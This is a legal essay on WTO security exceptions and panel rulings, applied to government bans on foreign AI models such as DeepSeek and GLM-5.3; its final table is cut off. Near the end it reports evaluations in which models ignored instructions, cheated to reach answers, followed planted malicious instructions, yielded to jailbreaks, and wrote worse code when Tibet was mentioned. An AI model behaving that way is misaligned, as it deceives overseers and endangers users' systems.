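The GATT, the GATS and TRIPS, the WTO's agreement on intellectual property, each have a security exception, and the wording differs little. *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025), a law school casebook, reprints all three.

GATT Article XXI has three paragraphs, and a government needs to satisfy only one of them. Paragraph (a) lets it withhold information if it considers disclosure would harm its essential security interests. Paragraph (c) lets it carry out its obligations under the United Nations Charter, for example by enforcing sanctions that the Security Council has ordered.

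Governments use paragraph (b) to defend trade restrictions. It permits any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in three circumstances:

1. The action relates to nuclear materials.
2. It relates to traffic in arms, or to traffic in other goods that directly or indirectly supplies a military establishment.
3. The government takes it "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

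The words "any action" leave the choice of measure open, so a government can use a tariff, a quota or a complete ban. "Essential" narrows the interests that count. The words "which it considers" clearly let the government judge some things for itself, but the grammar leaves unclear whether it judges only the need for the measure, or also which interests are essential, or even whether one of the three circumstances exists.

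Article XXI lacks two limits that apply to the general exceptions in Article XX. Under Article XX, a panel decides for itself whether a measure is necessary, and a government may not apply the measure in a way that discriminates arbitrarily between countries or disguises a restriction on trade. A February 1947 draft applied the limit on discrimination to security measures too, but the negotiators later moved the security exceptions into a separate clause without that limit. A government that meets the conditions of Article XXI may therefore discriminate openly by nationality.

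Article XIV *bis* of the GATS repeats the opening words of paragraph (b) of GATT Article XXI and its clause on war and emergencies. The GATS military clause covers services supplied directly or indirectly to provision a military establishment and does not mention arms. The nuclear clause adds fusion materials. Article XIV *bis* also requires members to inform the WTO's services council, "to the fullest extent possible", when they take or end measures under paragraphs (b) or (c). The GATT's text contains no such duty, but its members adopted a decision in 1982 calling for similar notice. Because the emergency clause is the same in both agreements, a panel hearing a services case would probably start from the rulings on goods.

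### Ukraine's complaint and Russia's defence

From January 2016, Russia barred Ukrainian goods bound for Kazakhstan from crossing its border with Ukraine and made them detour through Belarus, where they had to pass control points that checked seals and registration cards. In July, Russia applied the same rule to goods bound for the Kyrgyz Republic. It also banned transit to either country of goods on which its customs union charged import duty, and of foods on its sanctions list. Earlier bans, from November 2014, covered animal and plant products on that list that came through Belarus.

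Ukraine complained in September 2016 that these measures breached the GATT's guarantee of freedom of transit. According to the WTO panel report, *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019), Russia did not try to show otherwise. Russia argued that an emergency had arisen in 2014, that it had acted to protect its essential security interests, and that the panel could only note that Russia had invoked Article XXI.

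Russia was reluctant even to describe the emergency. At the second hearing it asked, in what it called a hypothetical question, whether there would be an emergency if a neighbouring country suffered unrest near the border and lost control of that border, refugees crossed it, and other countries imposed sanctions without United Nations authority. When the panel asked how closely this matched the facts, the Russian representative pointed to a paragraph in Ukraine's report on its own trade policy. The paragraph mentioned the annexation of Crimea and the military conflict in the east.

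The panel rejected Russia's argument that it had no power to review the defence, then reviewed the defence and accepted it. The panel added that Ukraine would have had a good case on the main transit rule in normal times. Neither side appealed, and WTO members adopted the report on April 26, 2019. A Ukrainian government working group had advised against an appeal because it expected the panel's reasoning to help Ukraine in other disputes, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Economy Ministry working group recommends refraining from appeal to WTO*. Russia called the outcome well balanced.

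### The panel's test

The panel decides as a matter of fact whether one of the listed circumstances exists. It defined an emergency in international relations as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, "heightened tension or crisis", or general instability "engulfing or surrounding a state". It based this definition on the surrounding text, since "war or other emergency" implies that war is one kind of emergency, and the clauses on nuclear materials and arms also concern defence, military matters and public order. Political and economic disputes between members, even serious ones, therefore qualify only if they give rise to defence, military or public order interests.

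The evidence of an emergency was strong in this case. The UN General Assembly passed a resolution on Ukraine's territorial integrity in March 2014, and its December 2016 resolution referred to the Geneva Conventions, which apply in armed conflict. Several countries also imposed sanctions on Russia. The panel declined to consider who was responsible for the situation, so Russia could rely on an emergency that the General Assembly had blamed on Russia's occupation of Crimea. This result is uncomfortable, but Article XXI does not mention responsibility, and a trade panel is badly placed to decide who started a war.

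The exception requires the government to have taken the measure during the emergency, which is a question of dates. All the Russian measures began between November 2014 and July 2016, so they easily met this condition.

The government then names its essential security interests. The panel described these as interests in the basic functions of a state, which are to protect its territory and people from external threats and to keep order at home. What these functions require depends on a country's situation and its perception of danger, so the choice is generally the government's, but it must choose in good faith. The panel's example of bad faith was a government that relabels ordinary trade interests, which it has agreed to pursue within the WTO, as security interests.

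The government must also explain its security interests well enough to show that they are genuine. The further the emergency is from armed conflict or a breakdown of public order, the more precisely the government has to state those interests. A country with hostile troops at its border hardly needs to explain why it has closed a railway crossing, but one that cites a tense diplomatic stand-off would have to identify what it is protecting, perhaps its power grid, and from what danger. Russia had barely stated its interests, but the panel still found its account "minimally satisfactory" because the situation was so close to war that the interests were obvious.

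Under the plausibility test, a measure fails if it is so remote from or unrelated to the emergency that the government could not plausibly have adopted it to protect the security interests it has named. Ukraine argued that Russia adopted the 2016 measures in retaliation for Ukraine's trade agreement with the European Union. The first of the measures took effect on the day Ukraine and the EU began to apply the agreement. The panel agreed that the measures were an immediate response to the agreement but found this only a partial explanation. Ukraine's decision to seek closer ties with the EU was connected to the events that led to the emergency. The measures also restricted traffic across a border that the conflict had made insecure. A measure can therefore pass the test even if it has an economic motive.

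Several governments had wanted closer review. Ukraine proposed that the panel check whether Russia could reasonably have concluded that the measures were necessary. Australia wanted a "sufficient nexus" between a measure and the security interest, and the EU wanted panels to check whether a measure was capable of protecting that interest. The panel instead left the question of necessity entirely to Russia, reasoning that the words "which it considers" would otherwise have no effect. A government that passes the plausibility test does not have to show that a milder measure would have failed.

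### Where later measures failed

Panels have since ruled on security defences by Saudi Arabia and the United States. The table shows the outcome of each defence and where it failed.

| Measure | Emergency | Taken during it | Interests stated | Plausible link | Excused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia's transit restrictions (2019 ruling) | Yes | Yes | Barely enough | Yes | Yes |
| Saudi obstacles to legal help for a Qatari broadcaster (2020) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
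| Saudi failure to prosecute piracy (2020) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| US steel and aluminium tariffs (2022) | No | Not decided | Not decided | Not decided | No |
| US labelling rule for Hong Kong goods (2022) | No | Not decided | Not decided | Not decided | No |

**Saudi Arabia–Intellectual Property.** In June 2017 Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt cut ties with Qatar, which they accused of supporting terrorism. A pirate service called beoutQ then began rebroadcasting sports channels belonging to beIN, a Doha-based media company. Qatar complained under TRIPS that Saudi Arabia had made it almost impossible for beIN to hire Saudi lawyers and had failed to prosecute the pirates.

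In Qatar's case against Saudi Arabia, the panel applied the test from the Russian case because the TRIPS security exception uses the same words as the GATT one. It found that an emergency in international relations existed because Saudi Arabia had broken off all diplomatic and economic relations with Qatar, a step governments rarely take. Saudi Arabia said it was protecting itself from terrorism and extremism, and the panel accepted this as a sufficient statement of its essential security interests.

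Denying beIN access to Saudi lawyers passed the plausibility test because it was plausibly part of a policy of ending all contact with Qataris. The failure to prosecute beoutQ did not pass, because Saudi prosecutors could have charged the pirates without dealing with any Qatari. The piracy also harmed companies from other countries that owned the broadcasting rights. This is the only case so far in which a measure has failed the test. Saudi Arabia appealed, and the two governments ended the dispute after reconciling.

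**The US steel and aluminium tariffs.** In March 2018 President Trump imposed tariffs of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium. The Commerce Department had reported that imports were weakening the domestic industries and so threatening national security. It wanted American mills to run at 80 per cent of capacity or more, when steel plants were running at under 75 per cent and aluminium plants at under 45. Several countries complained, and panels ruled on the complaints of China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye in December 2022.

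The panel in China's case (WTO, 2022) found that the tariffs exceeded the limits the United States had promised, and that exemptions for countries such as Australia, Brazil and South Korea breached MFN. The United States at first declined to say which of the three circumstances it relied on, arguing that any or all could apply. It eventually indicated that the public evidence best fitted the emergency clause.

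The United States argued that a worldwide glut of steel and aluminium was an emergency. Its evidence included a G7 communiqué and an OECD ministerial statement that called the excess capacity a serious concern. The panel required a situation "of a certain gravity or severity", with international tensions serious enough to affect how states conduct their relations, and found that the evidence did not establish this. In the same documents, governments agreed to work together on the problem, which makes the documents weak evidence of a crisis between those governments. The panels reached the same conclusion in all four cases, as Third World Network reported, and recommended that the United States bring the tariffs into line with its obligations.

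The early forecasts were wrong about where the American defence would fail. *The Russia - Traffic in Transit Panel Report*, a blog post from the day of the 2019 ruling, predicted that the United States could show an emergency fairly easily by pointing to any of its military operations abroad, but would struggle to connect one to steel tariffs. The steel panels never reached that connection, because the United States had relied on the steel glut, which they did not accept as an emergency. A 2022 blog post, *Some Questions after the WTO Panel Reports on the U.S. Section 232*, asked how the analysis would have gone with a different emergency. Had the United States cited a war, it would probably have met the first condition and then struggled to connect the war to the tariffs.

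**US–Origin Marking.** After China imposed a national security law on Hong Kong in 2020, President Trump declared that the territory was no longer autonomous enough for separate treatment under certain American laws. Starting that November, importers had to label goods from Hong Kong as made in China rather than Hong Kong. Hong Kong complained to the WTO.

The panel found that the rule breached the GATT's MFN duty on marks of origin, since the United States let goods from other members carry those members' names. It then examined whether events in Hong Kong amounted to an emergency, which it said required a situation of the utmost gravity, a "breakdown or near-breakdown" in relations between states. It accepted that the United States and other governments were deeply concerned about human rights in the territory, but found that relations had not deteriorated that far, since much of the ordinary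 business between the United States, China and Hong Kong had continued.

The United States appealed the steel and Hong Kong rulings, and because there is no Appellate Body to hear the appeals, the reports have not taken legal effect. They are still the most recent indication of how panels read the emergency clause. *If I Were an Appellate Body Post 1* (2023) argues that the panels sought to severely limit use of the exception, at a time when governments no longer think of security only in terms of extreme situations.

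The 2022 definitions seem narrower than the 2019 one. "Heightened tension or crisis" could describe a long period of hostility between two countries that still trade and negotiate, whereas "breakdown or near-breakdown" probably could not. The earlier cases would satisfy either definition, since Russia and Ukraine were in armed conflict and Saudi Arabia had cut all ties with Qatar. The difference matters most for rivalries short of war, including the one between the United States and China over AI. WTO panels do not have to follow one another's rulings, so a later panel could choose either definition.

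### Whether the exception is self-judging

The United States maintains that a government alone decides whether it has met the conditions of Article XXI(b). The United States (2018) told the WTO's Dispute Settlement Body that a panel could only note that a member had invoked the article. In 2026 it proposed that members end review altogether.

It accepts that a panel can be set up to hear such a case and in that sense has authority over it, but argues that no legal criteria exist by which a panel could judge what a state considers essential to its own security. It supports this with arguments from the text, the negotiations of the 1940s and what governments have done since.

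The textual argument for the American position is that "which it considers" governs everything after it, including the three circumstances. In the steel case brought by Norway, USTR's *U.S. Integrated Executive Summary* argued that "taken in time of" describes the action, not the interests, because governments take actions. That seems right, but it does little to support the American position. If the phrase describes the action directly, the existence of an emergency looks like a separate condition on the action, outside what the government "considers".

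The panel in the Russian case rejected the American reading, though it acknowledged that the grammar could support it. It reasoned that the three circumstances limit a government's discretion, and that they would limit very little if the government alone could decide whether they existed. A defender of the American view could answer that the list still guides governments that act honestly, and that other members can criticise those that do not. The panel also thought it contrary to the purpose of the WTO agreements for a member's obligations to depend only on its own will, and wrote that invoking the exception does not shield a challenged measure from all scrutiny.

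#### What the negotiators intended

The exception began as an American proposal for the charter of the International Trade Organization, which was never established. The panel drew on legal scholar Kenneth Vandevelde's study of the American delegation's internal records. In July 1947 the War Department's representative proposed that each member should interpret the security exception for itself, without review under the charter's disputes procedure. Other delegates feared that some countries would abuse such a clause and wreck the charter. One said it would be better to abandon the charter than to include the clause. The delegation voted against the proposal.

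Later that month the Dutch delegate asked what an "emergency in international relations" was. He worried about a very large loophole, since a country could protect its farmers by claiming that an emergency still existed because some peace treaties remained unsigned. The American delegate answered that the drafters had mainly had in mind the two years before the United States entered the Second World War, when it was at peace but had to control its trade tightly. He said the exception had to leave some latitude, but should not be so broad that countries could adopt commercial measures "under the guise of security".

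The next passage is the most helpful to the United States. Australia asked whether members could use the disputes procedure against security measures. The American delegate said they could, but nobody could claim that a member acting under the exception was violating the charter. A country harmed by the action could still seek "redress of some kind". The United States has since argued that the drafters meant for injured countries to seek compensation for lost trade, not for panels to rule on whether a security measure was lawful.

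The panel took the exchange as proof that security measures remained subject to dispute settlement. Both readings have some support. But the American delegate was speaking of actions "not in conflict with the terms" of the exception, and he did not say who decides whether an action conflicts with them. The delegation's own vote to reject a fully self-judging exception is better evidence on that point.

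#### What governments did afterwards

Governments rarely invoked the exception before 2016, and those that did usually denied that anyone could question their use of it. In 1949 Czechoslovakia complained about American export controls, and the United States replied that disclosing details would be contrary to its security interests. European countries made a similar argument in 1982, when they banned imports from Argentina during the Falklands War. In 1985 the United States accepted a panel on its embargo against Nicaragua only on condition that the panel not examine the security justification.

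Other members did not always defer to a security claim. In 1975 Sweden limited footwear imports, arguing that it needed a minimum of domestic production in case of war. *Security Exception in WTO Law* recounts that other members doubted the justification and pointed out that Sweden had given no detailed economic reasons. Sweden later ended the quotas on leather shoes.

The panel in the Russian case surveyed earlier practice under the exception and found no common understanding of it. It noted that before 1989 any member, including the accused one, could block a complaint from going to a panel, so statements from that period reflect a system without guaranteed review. Most of the disputes over the emergency clause arose from armed conflict or an acute crisis. The panel gave this no legal weight, but the pattern suggests that governments had generally reserved the clause for serious matters.

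At the meeting where the report was adopted, the United States said that every member whose security measures had drawn a complaint, including the EU and Canada, had shared its view that the exception is self-judging. By then both had changed their position. The EU said at the meeting that this reading had no basis in the WTO agreements, and Canada welcomed the panel's approach. Governments' views of the exception seem to depend partly on whether they are defending a measure or complaining about one.

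Weiler and colleagues reprint the American objections from that meeting. The United States complained that the panel had dealt with the textual question in two sentences. That is unfair, since the panel also examined the context, the purpose and the negotiations at length. The stronger American objection was that the panel had made Russia's case for Russia. Russia offered a hypothetical question and a reference to someone else's report, and the panel turned these into a successful defence because the conflict was public knowledge. A poorer or less prominent country in a less familiar crisis might not get the same help.

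The steel and Hong Kong panels also rejected the argument that the exception is self-judging. No panel has accepted it.

### Whether the plausibility test is circular

Other critics have asked whether the test limits governments enough. A government chooses the security interest and then has to show only that its measure plausibly protects it, so it can describe the interest to fit the measure. If the United States had said that its security required steel mills to run at 80 per cent of capacity, a tariff would almost automatically have been a plausible means, since tariffs raise domestic output.

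The Saudi case shows the same weakness. Failing to prosecute the pirates did nothing to protect Saudi Arabia from extremism, but if Saudi Arabia had named weakening Qatar's media as its interest, tolerating the pirates would have been a plausible way to pursue it. The government would then have had to admit that it tolerated them deliberately, so the test still has some force when a government is reluctant to state an embarrassing interest.

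The panel's reasoning about the emergency is also circular. A disagreement between states becomes an emergency only if it gives rise to defence, military or public order interests, but the panel inferred Russia's interests largely from the emergency itself. This mattered little in the Russian case, where the fighting was well documented, but it would matter more in a trade or technology dispute, where a panel would need to identify the interests at stake before it could decide whether there was an emergency.

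The duty of good faith is the main safeguard. It is meant to stop governments from relabelling trade interests as security interests, which requires being able to tell the two apart. *Separating the Political from the Economic* (2021), a legal and economic study of the Russian case, quotes the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 remark that "trade policy is national security policy". If Schelling was right, a panel will often find both kinds of interest in the same measure, as it did with Russia's transit restrictions.

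Economists would also ask whether a government chose a sensible means, which the test leaves out. Suppose a country can import steel at $40 a tonne. At that price its mills produce 20 tonnes and its factories use 80, so it imports 60. For each dollar the price rises, mills supply half a tonne more and factories buy half a tonne less.

| Policy | Domestic output | Domestic use | Imports |
|---|---|---|---|
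| None | 20 | 80 | 60 |
| Tariff of $10 a tonne | 25 | 75 | 50 |
| Production subsidy of $10 a tonne | 25 | 80 | 55 |
| Production subsidy of $20 a tonne | 30 | 80 | 50 |

If the country needs its mills to produce 25 tonnes in case of war, the $10 subsidy is better than the tariff because it achieves that without raising the price for factories. If the danger is reliance on foreign steel, the tariff is better because it cuts imports by ten tonnes, and a subsidy would have to be twice as large to do the same. The Commerce Department wanted domestic mills to use more of their capacity, which favours a subsidy. A panel could consider this under the general exceptions, where it decides whether a milder measure would have worked. Under the security exception, the government chooses between the two.

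## Whether the security exception covers foreign AI models

A government that bans the public from using a foreign chatbot can defend the ban under the security exception with an argument that has four premises:

1. The chatbot threatens an essential security interest, such as the secrecy of officials' work or the safety of the power grid.
2. One of the circumstances listed in the exception exists, usually an emergency in international relations.
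3. The government took the measure during that emergency.
4. The ban could plausibly protect the interest that the government has named.

If all four premises hold, the exception excuses the ban even if it singles out one country. Under the test from the Russian transit case, the government mostly decides the first premise for itself and the fourth is easy to satisfy, so for most bans on foreign AI, whether the exception applies depends on the second.

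### The security interest

Foreign AI models could contribute to espionage against officials, sabotage of a power grid and covert interference in elections, all of which threaten the basic functions of a state. A government would have more trouble invoking the security exception if its real worry were that domestic companies might lose customers.

Critics object that governments now describe almost any commercial aim as a security aim. *Data Network as Critical Infrastructure* (Peng, 2024) cites the 2017 US security strategy, which declared that economic security is national security. The US government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has both security and commercial aims. Its tasks include looking for backdoors in adversaries' systems and helping to ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards, according to NIST's page under the centre's new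 name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. China could cite the second task as evidence that American security findings serve American companies.

A partly commercial motive would probably not take a ban on foreign AI models outside the security exception. Russia won its case even though the panel accepted that its restrictions were partly a response to a trade agreement. Peng thinks the good-faith standard is hardest to apply when commercial and security motives are mixed, and suggests that a panel might suspect bad faith if a security rule substantially favours domestic suppliers. An American ban that covered DeepSeek but not France's Mistral would therefore look more like a good-faith security measure than one that covered every foreign model.

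The government would still have to name the interest precisely, because a country far from war cannot rely on the words "national security" alone. Stopping Chinese intelligence from reading what power engineers type into a chatbot would probably be precise enough. Peng proposes using critical infrastructure to separate real security claims from inflated ones. The WTO agreements contain no such test, but a government could more easily show good faith if it limited its ban to power companies, hospitals and telephone networks.

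### Rivalry, hacking and border clashes

Trade law scholars disagree about how much tension makes an emergency. *Disciplining Artificial Intelligence Policies* (2021), a book chapter, argues that the security exception can cover sanctions on AI products in a serious enough situation. It draws four factors from the Russian case: whether the situation concerns the international community, whether it is publicly known, whether it has lasted for some time, and whether other countries have imposed sanctions over it. The rivalry between the United States and China is well known and long-lasting, and each country has imposed sanctions and export controls on the other. But the UN General Assembly has passed no resolution on it like those on Ukraine.

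In the chapter's main example, the turmoil in Hong Kong was probably serious enough for the security exception to apply, but in December 2022 the panel on the American labelling rule found that it was not. The panel required a breakdown or near-breakdown in relations, which would be very hard to show between two countries that keep embassies with each other, trade heavily and agreed a truce in their tariff dispute in late 2025.

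State-backed hacking gives the United States a better argument. In February 2024, American agencies reported that a Chinese state group known as Volt Typhoon had hidden inside the networks of energy, water and transport operators, apparently to disrupt them in a future conflict. China denies involvement. Preparing to sabotage another country's infrastructure looks much like "latent armed conflict", one of the situations in the 2019 definition.

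Peng doubts that cyber risk can qualify, because it is now routine and the steel panel required a situation comparable in gravity to a war. But planted sabotage tools are much worse than routine espionage. A panel might accept this argument if the United States presented detailed evidence and had treated the intrusions as a crisis in its other dealings with China. Since the United States has mostly dealt with China as usual, a panel would probably find no emergency, though the question is close under the 2019 definition.

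The United States could also invoke a war between other countries, since the exception doesn't require the emergency to involve the country that the measure targets. The war in Ukraine is plainly an emergency, but a government would have to explain how removing a Chinese chatbot from its citizens' phones protects it from the effects of that war, and the connection seems remote.

India had the strongest case of any government that has banned Chinese apps. By official counts, 20 Indian and four Chinese soldiers died in the border fight of June 2020, the first deaths there in 45 years, and both armies then moved large numbers of troops to the area. China could answer that the fight lasted one night, that neither side used firearms, and that trade and diplomatic contact continued. Those facts make it debatable whether relations broke down, but they matter less under the 2019 definition, which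 covers heightened tension and latent conflict. A panel would also be reluctant to rule that a deadly clash between two nuclear powers was an ordinary dispute.

### A dangerous model with no hostile state behind it

GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, poses dangers that would exist even if the Chinese government had no interest in it. In simulations by the security research firm Irregular, it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage cyberattacks at least once, and in separate tests it repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). It also reached some correct answers by cheating, according to Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026).

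The natural objection is that an emergency "in international relations" must involve relations between states. On this view, a model that misbehaves is like a defective medicine, which may kill people without causing tension between governments.

The 2019 definition could cover some incidents caused by AI models. It includes general instability "engulfing or surrounding a state", which can arise without a hostile government, and the panel counted fighting between a government and private armed groups as armed conflict. If a runaway model shut down hospitals and payment systems in several countries, a panel could well find an emergency. The case would be stronger if the developer's government refused to help stop the model, because the incident would then be a dispute between states.

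In both situations the harm has already begun. Safety regulators want to act earlier, when all they have is a bad test result, which does not change relations between two countries. The security exception could therefore excuse an emergency response to a dangerous model but would almost never excuse prevention. The drafters of the 1940s did allow prevention for one technology, through a clause on nuclear materials that lets a government act without any emergency. Members would have to agree on something similar for AI before a government could use the exception that way.

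### The military supply clause

Another clause of Article XIV *bis* of the GATS, which also requires no emergency, covers services supplied directly or indirectly "for the purpose of provisioning a military establishment". It applies to a defence ministry's decision about which models its soldiers may use, and probably to a rule for companies that run software for the army.

A ban on public use is much harder to fit into the clause on provisioning a military. DeepSeek offers the chatbot to win users, and any benefit to the Chinese military would be a by-product of the service, not its purpose. The government could argue that data from a student who asks DeepSeek for help with an essay indirectly supplies the military, since Chinese law obliges companies to help the intelligence services. But if by-products were enough, the clause would also cover a foreign hotel chain, because the taxes it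 pays at home help to fund an army.

### Threats that don't end

The third premise concerns timing, and it suits a sudden crisis better than a lasting risk. Peng finds the phrase "taken in time of" confusing when applied to cybersecurity, which governments have to manage permanently. A government can reply that the exception sets no time limit, and that the emergency between Russia and Ukraine had lasted about five years when the panel ruled.

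India's TikTok ban raises the question of whether the exception still applies after an emergency ends. The ministry acted two weeks after the border clash, so the ban easily met the condition at first. India and China agreed on patrols along the disputed border in October 2024 and resumed direct flights in 2025, but TikTok stayed blocked. India could argue that it "took" the action in 2020 and that nothing in the text requires it to stop. China could point out that members are supposed to report the end of such measures under Article XIV *bis*, which suggests the drafters expected them to end. China's reading is more sensible, since otherwise one week of fighting could justify a permanent ban, but no panel has decided the point.

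Some newer trade agreements avoid these problems. The security exception in the CPTPP, a Pacific agreement whose members include Japan, Canada and Australia, has no list of circumstances. RCEP, an Asian agreement that includes China, Japan and South Korea, lists the protection of critical public infrastructure separately from emergencies. Peng reads this as freeing such protection from the emergency requirement. These clauses excuse breaches only of the agreements that contain them. If South Korea banned DeepSeek nationwide, China could still complain at the WTO, where the older wording applies.

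### Indian apps and American chips

Scholars' conclusions about how the exception applies to technology depend largely on how much they think a panel may review. Rajpurohit and Dangi (2020), in *Is India's Ban on TikTok and other Apps Justified by the WTO*, accept that India's ban on 247 Chinese apps appears to breach MFN, but argue that the security exception fully excuses it. They reject the panel's ruling in the Russian case and read the exception as self-judging because the text refers to a member's own security interests, the words "it considers" appear in the security exception but not in the general exceptions, and the negotiators in 1947 meant to leave the decision to each government.

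The comparison with the general exceptions shows that a government decides for itself whether a measure is necessary, but not that it also decides whether an emergency exists. India does not need the argument. The border tensions are its best evidence of an emergency under the ruling that Rajpurohit and Dangi reject, though they mention the tensions only as a reason to fear misuse of data. Their conclusion is probably right for 2020, but for a different reason.

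Writers were more doubtful that the security exception covered Australia's exclusion of Huawei from its 5G network, for which Australia could point to no border clash. *Disciplining Artificial Intelligence Policies* cites Voon, who expected Australia to face "significant challenges" if China complained, and Zhou and Kong, who thought the ban unjustifiable.

In December 2022 China began a WTO dispute (DS615) over American controls on exports of advanced chips, which developers need to train large AI models. China claims that the controls breach the most-favored-nation rule and the GATT's ban on export restrictions, among other rules. The United States replied that national security is a political matter that the WTO cannot review. China has revised its complaint three times, most recently in January 2025, but the case has not gone to a panel. *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on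 Tariffs and Trade* (Jaffe 2026) reviews the dispute in detail.

Jaffe finds it "a surprisingly close call" whether the controls breach the basic rules and whether the exception excuses them. Governments had long assumed such controls were lawful and seldom tested the assumption. In its 1949 complaint, Czechoslovakia argued that the American controls went far beyond war materials and that practically anything could count as "war potential". The members rejected the complaint by 17 votes to 1 without settling what the military clause means.

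China makes a similar argument today. It says the American control list has about 2,800 items, compared with about 1,800 under international arrangements, and that American law lists technological leadership as an aim of the controls. The United States could answer that advanced chips are useful for designing weapons and breaking codes.

The chip controls are still more likely than a chatbot ban to qualify for the security exception, because the GATT's military clause covers trade in goods that indirectly supplies a military, and some Chinese buyers do supply the army. A rule that stops sales to those buyers fits the clause well, but one that stops sales to every Chinese company fits less well unless the United States can show that chips sold to civilian companies regularly reach the military. A government that bans a consumer app has no comparable way to avoid the emergency requirement.

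### What researchers know about the risks

The fourth premise doesn't require a government to prove that a foreign model is dangerous, but the evidence still matters because it shows which danger a ban could plausibly reduce.

The research on DeepSeek's own service mostly concerns poor security. Three companies that sell security products, Feroot Security, NowSecure and Wiz, found the flaws that Virginia's governor cited. DeepSeek fixed one of them, an exposed database, soon after Wiz reported it. Researchers who tested logins from North America saw no data going to China Mobile, though they could not rule it out for other users.

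None of this proves that the Chinese government reads DeepSeek's data. An unnamed American official told Reuters in June 2025 that the company shared user information with Chinese surveillance bodies, but the American government published no evidence. The best public evidence is DeepSeek's privacy policy, which states that the company stores data in China, together with Article 7 of China's intelligence law, cited by Rajpurohit and Dangi, which requires organisations to support state intelligence work. A panel would probably find that enough to make the fear plausible.

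CAISI's first evaluation, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, according to GovConExec's *NIST Review*. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. With a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat a model's safeguards, the DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

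Later evaluations found Chinese models more capable and, in some respects, better protected. CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested in April, was about eight months behind the best American models. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. The table shows four models' percentage scores on three of CAISI's tests.

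| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building attacks on the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with a public jailbreak, but none of ten requests to build an attack with no obviously criminal purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. But none of 31 public methods for hijacking an agent worked on it.

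Britain's AISI and America's CAISI jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, so these results are weak evidence of how the models would perform against well-protected companies.

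GLM-5.3 is the most recent Chinese model on NIST's list of this work. Z.ai delayed releasing the model's weights by two weeks for safety work because it considered the model so capable at hacking, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

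China would have several criticisms of CAISI's work. In its safeguard tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI ran the American models as the public gets them, with the developers' extra filters, but ran the Chinese models from downloaded weights on its own servers. CAISI acknowledged that Z.ai's own service might perform differently. The comparison is fair for someone who downloads the weights, who can also strip out the safeguards, but not for someone who uses Z.ai's website. Estimates of how far China is behind also vary. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models at hacking, while Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a shorter overall gap, as estimated by Mozilla.

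American models are better at hacking than Chinese ones, which is awkward for any government that wants to ban Chinese models as hacking tools. The government could fairly reply that an American developer can monitor its users and cut them off, which nobody can do once a criminal has downloaded a model. But criminals abroad could still download GLM-5.3 after the United States had banned it, so the ban would mainly affect people who were never going to attack anyone. That makes the ban a weak measure, but a weak measure can still pass the plausibility test.

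### Whether a ban has to reach downloaded models

If the government's reason is access to data, a ban that covers DeepSeek's app and website but not its downloadable weights fits that reason closely, because prompts go to China only when people use DeepSeek's own service. Exempting the weights also suggests good faith, since the government has restricted only what causes the danger it has named.

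A ban that also covers copies of a model running on servers in Ohio has little to do with access to data. Such a ban is one of the few AI restrictions that could fail the plausibility test, as Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute broadcast pirates did. CAISI's tests would not help the government defend the ban, because CAISI ran the weights on its own servers and so learned nothing about where DeepSeek sends data.

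The government could instead name manipulation as the danger, because a hidden instruction or a bias stays in the weights when a model is downloaded. The American security company CrowdStrike reported some evidence of this in November 2025. In its tests, DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious flaws about 19 per cent of the time, and about 27 per cent when the prompt mentioned that the customer was in Tibet. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded model, so DeepSeek's servers could not have caused the difference. The company thought the effect might be an accidental result of training the model to follow Chinese political rules.

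Even an accidental flaw of this kind would make it plausible that a ban on the weights protects systems such as the software in power stations. A government would be wise to give this reason from the start. If it first defended the ban by citing data access and changed its account only after China pointed out that the Ohio copies send nothing abroad, a panel would have grounds to doubt its good faith.

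### Four measures under the test

The verdicts below assume that each measure breaches a trade rule unless the table states otherwise, and that a panel follows the rulings so far. The app ban appears twice because the verdict depends on who imposes it.

| Measure | Weakest premise | Does the exception excuse it? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US ban on DeepSeek on government devices | Emergency | Probably not, but the purchasing carve-outs protect most of the ban | High that most of it is lawful |
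| Nationwide US ban on the DeepSeek app | Emergency | Probably not | Moderate |
| India's nationwide app ban | Timing, now that tensions have eased | Probably yes in 2020, uncertain now | Moderate for 2020, low for now |
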